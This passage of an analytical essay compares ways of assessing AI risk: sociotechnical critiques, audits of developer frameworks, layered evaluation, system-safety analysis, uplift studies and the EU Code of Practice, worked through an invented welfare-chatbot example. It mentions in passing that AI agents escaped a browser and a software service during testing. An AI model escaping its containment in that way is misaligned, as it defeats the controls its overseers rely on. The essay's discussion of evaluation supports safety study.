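The most influential statement that these experts are too narrow a group is *AI safety on whose terms?* (Lazar and Nelson, 2023), published in *Science* a few months before the Bletchley summit. Lazar and Nelson pointed out that the large AI companies said they were investing heavily in AI safety research while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harm from their current products. Alondra Nelson had recently helped to make AI policy as acting director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy.

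Lazar and Nelson dispute the method of assessing AI risk as much as the list of dangers. They argue that the technical agenda that then dominated the field could not answer critical questions about advanced AI, and concluded that "Only a sociotechnical approach can truly limit current and potential dangers of advanced AI." Their inclusion of potential dangers separates them from critics who think talk of future danger is a distraction. They accept that more capable systems may bring new dangers, but deny that computer scientists can deal with them alone. Lazar's research group explains in *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science* that the aim is to place the risks of AI, as a technical system, within the broader social systems it is part of.

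If these critics are right, a developer needs sociologists, lawyers and people with experience of the affected institutions before it decides what to test, because these people know how things go wrong in hospitals, courts and welfare offices. The Cumbrian sheep farmers similarly knew things about their hills that the scientists' model left out. The argument is weaker where the danger depends mostly on technical facts. A sociologist can say little about whether a model can break out of a browser, but more about why the engineers who saw it happen did not raise the alarm.

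OpenAI's vocabulary suggests that this argument has had little influence on the company. Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026), in *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, collected 424 articles that OpenAI had posted on its website between December 2015 and July 2025. Only 16 used "ethics" or a related word. In 2024, words such as "safe" and "safety" appeared 687 times, "risk" 386 times and "ethics" seven times. The article that used "ethics" most was an announcement about a new compliance officer whose job title at Uber had included the word. Of 52 research articles that OpenAI had labelled "Ethics & Safety", seven mentioned ethics in the text.

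Counting words cannot show what a company does. An article might describe biased answers as a safety problem, and 31 of the 180 OpenAI publications in the study used the language of ethics. But job advertisements, budgets and committees tend to follow a company's vocabulary, so a firm that describes its problems as matters of safety and risk is likely to look for people trained in those subjects.

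Some people defend the narrower meaning of "AI safety". Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’* quotes Mike Solana of the venture capital firm Founders Fund, who called the wider use a "purposeful confusion of terms". He contrasted the survival of civilisation with whether an image generator shows enough diversity among car mechanics, and argued that the confusion helps campaigners who are good at navigating bureaucracies. Solana's worry about priorities is fair, but he compares the gravest possible danger with a trivial example of bias. His argument would have been harder to make if he had used discrimination in housing or policing as the example.

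*What Is AI Safety?* starts from the simple view that any research project belongs to the field if it aims to prevent or reduce harm caused by AI. By that definition, a sociologist studying unfair welfare decisions is as much a safety researcher as an engineer studying deception by models. Gieryn's concept of boundary work describes resistance to such a definition. The resistance may be sensible, since a field that covers everything has no clear priorities, but it also determines who receives grants and invitations.

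### What developers know, and what they don't

Developers can answer their critics best on technical questions. Their staff know how they trained a model, which techniques improve its performance and which earlier tests failed. A newcomer would need months to learn as much and would probably miss dangers that an insider would see at once. A company can also run a test the same day, without waiting for a contract.

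This expertise covers what a model can do and how to change it. It does not extend to how a burglar chooses a house or how a welfare office handles appeals, and it gives nobody special authority over how much risk other people should bear. The frameworks leave the company to judge all of these matters. OpenAI's makes its leadership responsible for final decisions, "including accepting residual risks", and the Anthropic policy that Stelling and colleagues assessed gave the final decision to the chief executive and an officer who oversaw the policy. Someone has to make that decision, and a chief executive can at least be held accountable for it. Companies in other dangerous industries also make such decisions, but within limits that regulators set.

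Public bodies now offer a second source of expertise. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models from the leading companies with its own staff, so the government no longer has to rely on developers' claims about what a model can do. An institute of this kind can hire specialists who would not work for a developer, and ministers answer to voters for what it does. But ministers, as well as companies, can narrow the list of risks, as the government did in 2025 when it decided that the institute would not focus on bias. As long as an institute needs a developer's agreement to see a model before release, it also faces the same limits on timing and scope as private testers.

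Private testers are also gaining access. In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. By October METR's researchers had the same access to Anthropic's internal systems as its employees. They could use it to examine discarded test runs or ask an engineer why an alarm did not stop an experiment, which nobody can do through a public chatbot. State governments are taking up audits as well, Illinois through SB 315 and California through a registry of auditors.

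Brundage and colleagues want to turn such arrangements into a profession. They propose that independent experts verify companies' claims and assess whole organisations, including models that companies use only internally. They describe four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which they equate with the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At the second level, auditors see more confidential material and rely less on the company's statements. The highest level would let auditors rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to audit at the two upper levels. Brundage and colleagues also want findings to expire when the facts behind them change, because a company may alter a model days after an auditor approves it.

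### Can an auditor reject the list?

An auditor has a reason to please the company that picks and pays it. Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose their financial ties, stop companies from shopping around for a lenient firm, and impose a waiting period on people who move between auditing and industry. They also want a body to supervise the auditors, modelled on the one that oversees the auditors of American public companies, with government-approved standards. Until a system like this exists, the developer chooses its own auditor. Anthropic chose to give METR's staff access, and three METR staff members co-wrote the auditing proposal. METR may be the most capable candidate, but the choice also keeps the work within the network that Ahmed and co-authors described.

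The standard that auditors apply matters as much as their independence. Anthropic's 2025 policy provided for an outside review about once a year, but limited it to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". G42 promised annual audits of whether it had followed its framework. On these terms, even a strict and honest auditor could only confirm that a company had done what it said it would do.

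California's SB 53 gives the same approach legal force. A large developer that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, although Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains unclear. The fines give companies a reason to keep their commitments, but also a reason to make few precise ones, because vague commitments are hard to breach.

What counts as a risk can depend heavily on the standard used. In a hypothetical case, a company's framework lists biological weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous AI. During a review, an outsider finds that landlords use the company's model to rank applicants for flats, and that it ranks people with foreign names lower.

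| Type of review | Standard | What happens to the finding |
|---|---|---|
| Procedural review, as in Anthropic's 2025 policy | Whether staff followed the company's procedures | Outside the review |
| Enforcement of SB 53 | The company's own published framework | No breach, because the framework does not mention housing |
| Audit on the model of Brundage and colleagues | The company's claims and policies, the law, and industry's best practice | Auditors could report it as unintended behaviour that harms third parties |
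| Review with power over the list (hypothetical) | Whether the list covers the serious harms that people could foresee | The company has to add the risk or justify leaving it out |

Brundage and colleagues propose audits that go further than current practice. Auditors could choose their own measures, widen their scope when they found something unexpected, and consider the law as well as the company's framework. The audits would cover four kinds of risk: misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and social effects such as addiction to chatbots. This is broader than most frameworks, but Brundage and colleagues chose the four categories themselves, and the concentration of wealth and power that worries Vertesi and her colleagues does not obviously fit any of them. "Industry's best practice" also depends on what the companies already do, and the best of them scored 10% on consulting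 the public.

A defender could fairly answer that an AI auditor doesn't need to find the landlords, because housing regulators and courts already deal with discrimination. That answer holds if the regulator can find out that a model was involved and get evidence about it, which may require access that only the auditor has. An auditor who could pass the finding on would help even without any power over the list.

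It is hard to say who should have power over the list. Participants in a workshop that Lazar helped to organise, described by Stanford Ethics in Society, noted that much work on AI safety leaves out community advocacy groups, which they thought might bring significant knowledge. They could not settle what role these groups should play. One comparison was with citizens who keep a constitution alive through lawsuits and civil disobedience. Bommasani suggested that developers would first have to reveal more about how they build models, because outsiders cannot choose a good moment to intervene in a process they cannot see. Developers' secrecy therefore limits who can take part as well as what testers can find.

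The European Union now sets some of the terms itself. Developers can sign its Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act, and those that sign must send the EU's AI Office a framework that meets specified criteria. They still write their own frameworks but no longer decide alone what these must contain. The AI Office then needs staff who can tell a good framework from a merely complete one, and many people with that skill work for the developers or belong to the network that advises them.

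## How can the setting of use be built into risk assessment?

Critics of capability-centred assessment have offered two methods that an auditor or regulator could use to look beyond a company's own list of risks. One adds tests of people and institutions to the tests that developers already run. The other, which comes from engineers who study accidents, starts from the harm and works back to whoever could have prevented it.

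### Three layers of testing

In *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023) sorted safety tests by how much of the setting of use they cover. Tests at the capability layer examine the model and its parts, such as outputs, training data and filters. The human interaction layer covers what happens to people who use the system, including whether it works equally well for all of them and whether they trust it too much. The systemic impact layer covers effects on institutions, the economy and the environment, some of which arise only when very many people use the same system.

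Weidinger and colleagues' main example is misinformation. A capability test can count a model's factual errors, but whether anyone believes them depends on who reads them and whether the application labels its output as synthetic. Whether public debate suffers depends on fact-checkers and on other sources that people trust. Researchers can work on all the layers at once, and forecasts or studies of comparable technologies can give early hints about systemic effects. Weidinger and colleagues call capability testing critical but insufficient. They all worked at Google DeepMind, so this alternative came partly from inside a leading developer.

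In a post about the work, Google DeepMind (2023) gave model developers most of the responsibility for the capability layer, companies that build applications most of it for human interaction, and outside bodies most of it for systemic impact. This division makes sense because a company that sells a tutoring app knows its pupils better than the model's developer does, but it leaves developers mainly with the tests they were already running.

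Weidinger and colleagues collected every safety evaluation of generative AI known to them by 10 October 2023. Three-quarters tested text output, and most tested capabilities, while evaluations of human interaction and systemic impact were rare. A follow-up, *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI* (Rauh, Marchal and colleagues, 2024), extended the search to 15 December 2023, classified more than 200 evaluations and found the same "context gap". The gap was narrower for socioeconomic harms and harms to people's autonomy, where researchers had more often studied users or society.

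These surveys describe the field about a year after ChatGPT's release, too soon for anyone to have finished a long study of its effects. They also count an automated set of questions and a year's fieldwork in a hospital as one evaluation each. Later work suggests that the imbalance lasted. *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems* (2024) cites reviews finding that most evaluations tested single answers to prompts written by researchers. Tests with longer conversations usually assumed a malicious user. Bo and colleagues noticed a recent rise in large experiments on emotional reliance and on flattery by chatbots, but the researchers they surveyed in 2026 still named time, money and access to participants as the main obstacles to studying people. None of these sources provides a new count by layer, so it is unclear how far the gap has closed.

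Bo and colleagues also give an example of what can go wrong when a field skips the human layer. Researchers on explainable AI built tools that show users why a model reached its answer, assuming this would help them make better decisions. When others tested the tools on people, they found that explanations could make users rely too much on the model and make worse decisions.

Tests can also mislead when developers reuse them for a broader purpose. Rauh and colleagues describe two sets of sentences that researchers wrote to check whether a program links pronouns to the right person regardless of gender stereotypes about jobs. Developers now commonly use them to measure bias in general, and similar tests have spread to image generators. A model could pass these tests and still treat people unfairly because of their religion, age or disability. This is the portability trap that Selbst and his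 co-authors described, applied to tests.

### Starting from the losses

The best-known method in system safety is System-Theoretic Process Analysis, which the engineer Nancy Leveson developed. Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent, such as deaths or people wrongly deprived of income, and the hazardous conditions that could lead to them. Next they draw a control structure, a diagram of who can instruct or restrain whom and what information each controller gets back. For each control, they ask whether harm could follow if someone failed to use it, used it wrongly, used it at the wrong time or stopped too soon. They then look for reasons why that might happen, such as a manager having out-of-date information.

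No step requires a score for the model or a record of past accidents. Analysts often find hazards that arise even when every component works as its designer intended, the kind of failure that Perrow and other accident theorists described.

*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) uses these ideas to criticise the first *International AI Safety Report*, which 96 experts published ahead of the Paris summit. Dobbe asks how the experts chose their list of risks, but he objects mainly to the report's definitions. The report defines a system as one or more models combined with components such as interfaces and content filters, which leaves out the user and the organisation. It defines safety chiefly as avoiding harmful outputs. Dobbe thinks these definitions confuse safety with reliability, which is how consistently a component does its job. An accurate facial recognition program can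 still help a government persecute a minority. Weather forecasts for aviation are sometimes wrong, but flying remains safe because pilots receive new measurements and train for sudden changes.

Dobbe also objects to the phrase "unintended harm" for the results of malfunctions. Once developers know that a model invents facts, they can foresee that someone will act on an invented fact, and calling the harm unintended shifts the burden to users who cannot spot the fault. He welcomed the experts' endorsement of system safety at the start of their chapter on managing risk, but noted that it was missing from their summary and recommendations. He thinks they underrate what Leveson calls the curse of flexibility. Software has few physical limits, so designers keep adding functions until nobody understands what it should do.

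Dobbe concludes from this that "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron, and that simpler systems would serve many safety-critical settings better. His argument supports the narrower claim that nobody can certify a model as safe for every use. It doesn't show that general-purpose AI can't be used safely, since operating systems are general-purpose too and engineers build safe systems on top of them. The distinction between reliability and safety is sounder, though his aviation example depends on pilots having time to react. When software acts faster than anyone can intervene, as agents sometimes do, component reliability matters much more.

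### A welfare chatbot under both methods

Suppose a benefits office puts a chatbot on its website to advise people on what they can claim. A contractor built it on a large developer's general-purpose model. Caseworkers still decide each claim, and a tribunal hears appeals. The details and figures that follow are invented.

At the capability layer, the contractor asks the chatbot 1,000 questions written by benefits lawyers, and it answers 98% correctly. The contractor also finds and corrects some answers that used last year's payment rates.

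At the human interaction layer, researchers watch claimants use the chatbot. Of 10,000 eligible people, 2,000 leave out the fact that entitles them to money, such as caring for a disabled parent, because they don't know it matters. The chatbot answers correctly based on what they wrote, so it tells them they don't qualify. It also misleads 160 of the other 8,000 because it has a 2% error rate. Halving the error rate would help 80 people, while asking everyone about caring would help 1,000 if it caught half of the omissions.

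A system safety analysis of the same chatbot starts with the losses: eligible people go without money, others receive too much and later have to repay it, and people cannot get mistakes corrected. The analysts then map the people and organisations around the chatbot, and each one they add reveals another hazard.

| Added to the analysis | Hazard | Who could control it |
|---|---|---|
| The model alone | The chatbot quotes old payment rates | The contractor |
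| Claimants | People leave out a fact, receive a "no" and never apply | The contractor, by having the chatbot ask |
| Caseworkers | They assume that the chatbot has checked a claimant's documents, which it never does | The office, by assigning the check |
| Appeals | People whom the chatbot turns away have no official refusal to appeal against | The office, by accepting late claims that follow wrong advice |

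The last hazard also distorts the office's own information. Managers may judge the quality of decisions by the number of successful appeals. People who don't apply can't appeal, so bad advice could lower that number, and managers could mistake the drop for an improvement. An analyst who follows the information back to each controller would find this problem. A researcher using the three layers would find it only if they thought to trace people who had asked the chatbot and then not applied.

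The diagram cannot show how many claimants leave out an important fact, so the office would still need the study of users. The analysis also would not have found the old payment rates unless someone had tested the chatbot's answers. The same kind of diagram might have helped OpenAI before the attack on Hugging Face by showing where a warning could fail to reach the leaders responsible for incidents.

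*Red Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025) similarly recommends that red teams also examine the organisation that built the model and the society that will use it. A red team for the benefits office would then need a caseworker and someone who has lost an appeal, as well as people skilled at writing tricky prompts.

### Measuring what people can do with a model

Frontier-risk assessment already has a version of a human interaction test, the uplift study. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends that developers run such studies routinely. It argues that red-teaming usually stops once the model produces something harmful, without testing whether anyone could use that output or could have managed as well with a search engine.

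Their design compares people who have only ordinary tools, the model working alone, and people working with the model. The main measure is the uplift ratio

*U* = (performance of people with the model) ÷ (performance of people without it).

If novices complete 10% of a task without the model and 30% with it, *U* is 3. If the model alone completes 40%, the novices are lowering its performance, and assessors should worry more about someone who gives it the whole task. Assessors would not know this unless they also tested the model alone.

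Vaccaro and colleagues list nine earlier results from public evaluations. Four gave no sample size, and only one came with published data. The ratio was 0.94 in a study of 15 teams planning biological attacks and 1.15 in an OpenAI study of 100 people, but neither result was statistically significant. Anthropic's report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave a ratio of 2.1 for drafting a plan to acquire biological weapons, while a later Anthropic trial on the same kind of task found a ratio of 1.5 for the same model. Either small samples or changes in design could explain that gap.

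They want larger trials, because overlooking a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm. A trial should have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would worry its designers. When researchers find no clear effect, they should show that any remaining effect is below a limit they set in advance. If the smallest worrying effect were a doubling of the success rate, the biology trial with 153 novices would have had far less than a 95% chance of detecting it.

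When few people succeed unaided, one person's result can change the ratio greatly. If one person in 50 succeeds without the model and four in 50 succeed with it, *U* is 4. If that one person had failed, *U* would have been infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a warning that requires the highest level of scrutiny. They recommend reporting the raw scores along with the ratio, and in cases like this the raw scores are more informative.

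Researchers cannot ask volunteers to build a weapon, so they need a safe task that predicts performance on the dangerous one. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest describing each task by 18 features, such as the expertise it needs, and calculating how similar two tasks are. In their example, designing a way to make a harmless protein has a similarity of 0.78 to planning how to acquire dangerous biological material, which their formula converts into an 88% chance that the harmless task is a valid substitute. They chose the formula's parameters for illustration, and the same parameters would give a task with zero similarity a 68% chance of being valid. The example therefore shows how to do the calculation but does not show that it works. They acknowledge that researchers still have to settle the details by experiment.

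Although Vaccaro and colleagues designed the method to assess misuse, the benefits office could use it too. With the invented figures above, the chatbot answers 98% of lawyers' questions correctly, but only 78.4% of eligible people receive the right advice. If 70% of a comparison group got the right advice from the office's leaflets and telephone line, *U* would be 1.12. If 85% did, *U* would be 0.92, and a chatbot that had passed its capability test would have left claimants worse off.

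### What the EU's Code of Practice asks for

While the European Union was drafting its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, Dobbe complained that splitting technical and non-technical measures between separate working groups made it hard to deal with the interactions between them. The Commission published the final Code in July 2025. Its safety and security chapter, which applies to models with systemic risk, requires developers to consider many sources of risk besides capabilities, including the number of users, how they release the model, the degree of human oversight, and the balance between attackers and defenders.

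Developers that sign the chapter also agree to gather evidence from outside model testing, such as records of past incidents and interviews with experts. After release, they must keep monitoring the model, for example through user feedback, and report serious incidents. These measures cover much of what critics mean by deployment context, including the number of users, which capability thresholds ignore.

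The list of harms is narrower. Every signatory has to assess four risks: CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The Code also tells developers to look for other risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but developers initially decide which of these are systemic. Wrong advice about benefits in one country would probably not qualify. The AI Act has separate rules for high-risk uses, including systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for benefits. A chatbot that only gives advice might not fit that description either.

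### Late evidence, slow studies and rare disasters

Frontier-risk researchers have good reasons for not relying on evidence about use. The most general one comes from David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, people can easily change it but cannot foresee its effects. By the time the effects are clear, the technology is so embedded that changing it is slow and expensive. As an example, Collingridge described an early British royal commission on the motor car, which thought the most serious problem was the dust that cars raised from untarred roads.

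Collingridge's dilemma is an older form of the evidence dilemma, which capability tests are one way to address. His answer was to prefer decisions that are easy to reverse. Staged releases, such as OpenAI's release of Astra, follow that advice. The benefits office could try the chatbot in one district for three months, trace people who asked it for advice but did not apply, and switch it off if too many of them had been eligible.

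However, small trials miss rare harms. If something goes badly wrong in one conversation in 10,000, a trial of 1,000 conversations has about a 10% chance of including at least one case. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 30,000 conversations. Staged release also depends on being able to stop the release, so it cannot be used for open-weight models.

The number of possible uses is less of an obstacle if developers don't have to study all of them. Under Google DeepMind's division of responsibility, the benefits office and its contractor would study claimants, and the model's developer would not need to know how appeals work. But a small charity that offers the same advice through the same model could not pay for a trial, so its users would have less protection than the office's. A regulator or a group of charities could pay for one study that all the charities could use.

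Speed is a harder problem. Vaccaro and colleagues note that models improve from week to week, while a large study with people can take months. They propose using earlier trials to learn how benchmark scores relate to uplift, then estimating a new model's uplift from its scores alone. Researchers would reserve human trials for spot checks and for models whose estimated uplift exceeded a set limit. This method needs far more good trials than anyone has yet run, and it relies on benchmark scores, which poorly predicted what novices could do in the biology trial. Some findings about settings, though, still hold after a model is replaced. When the office changes to a newer chatbot, claimants will probably still leave out the fact that matters, and the appeal rules will be the same.

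Monitoring can't supply evidence about a disaster that has never happened, and this limits one of the two alternatives more than the other. The upper layers of Weidinger and colleagues' framework rely largely on observing people and institutions, and there may be nothing to observe. System safety analysts don't need a record of disasters, because they look for ways that control could fail, and near misses can show them where to look. But they can only examine failures that they think of. OpenAI's engineers would not have learned from a diagram that an agent could escape through the software service they had just rebuilt, but they might have learned it from a capability test.

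### Can the two approaches work together?

The two approaches therefore need each other's findings, but the researchers who produce them seldom refer to one another. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, collected 3,555 papers, about half from two AI ethics conferences and half from AI safety. An AI model scored 3,536 of them on how directly they engage with the other field and how far they integrate its ideas. The two scores together place each paper in one of four forms of engagement. The last column of this table applies each form to the invented chatbot.

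| Form of engagement | Papers | What it would mean for the welfare chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Radical confrontation | 32 | Each group tells the office that the other's tests are worthless |
| Disengagement | 3,373 | The developer tests for cyberattack skills, a university studies claimants, and neither mentions the other |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | 72 | The office files both sets of results and nobody compares them |
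| Critical bridging | 59 | The two groups study how the developer's safeguards affect claimants, and record where they still disagree |

Disengagement accounts for 95.4% of the papers, but that figure overstates the hostility between the fields. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tensions, but they also count papers that have no reason to mention the other field, which might include one on the mathematics of neural networks. They also excluded self-described sociotechnical AI safety work, where one would expect much of the bridging. The scores are uncertain too. When they checked 272 papers by hand, their agreement with the model was only fair to moderate at first, and became substantial after they had read the model's reasons and changed some of their own scores.

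Papers on the same problem can differ in form. Compartmentalised coexistence is about twice as common in AI safety papers as in AI ethics papers (2.7% against 1.4%), while radical confrontation is more than four times as common in AI ethics papers (1.5% against 0.3%). Helfrich's call to drop the term "frontier AI" fits this pattern, as do the footnotes that mention her criticism without answering it.

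Coexistence can leave a hazard that neither side looks for. Suppose the developer strengthens a filter that stops conversations about suicide and refers the user to a helpline. The filter does well in the developer's tests. On the benefits website, people applying for disability payments have to describe their mental health, and some mention suicidal thoughts. The filter ends their conversations, so the claimants with the most serious illnesses get the least advice. The university's study missed this problem because it took place before the change.

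Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recommend research on this kind of conflict between safeguards, citing evidence that methods for reducing toxic language in models have made the models more biased against marginalised groups. They also see an opportunity in the question of what evaluations can prove, because around three-quarters of the engaged papers in both fields raise it. But none of the 59 bridging papers deals with technical work on robustness, compared with about a fifth of the disengaged papers.

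Combining the methods would give the benefits office better evidence, but the office would still have to make the decision. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh want researchers to separate disputes about facts from conflicts of values. A study could measure how many claimants leave out the fact that matters. Whether shorter telephone queues are worth wrongly turning away some eligible people is a question of values, and the office would have to defend its answer to the public.
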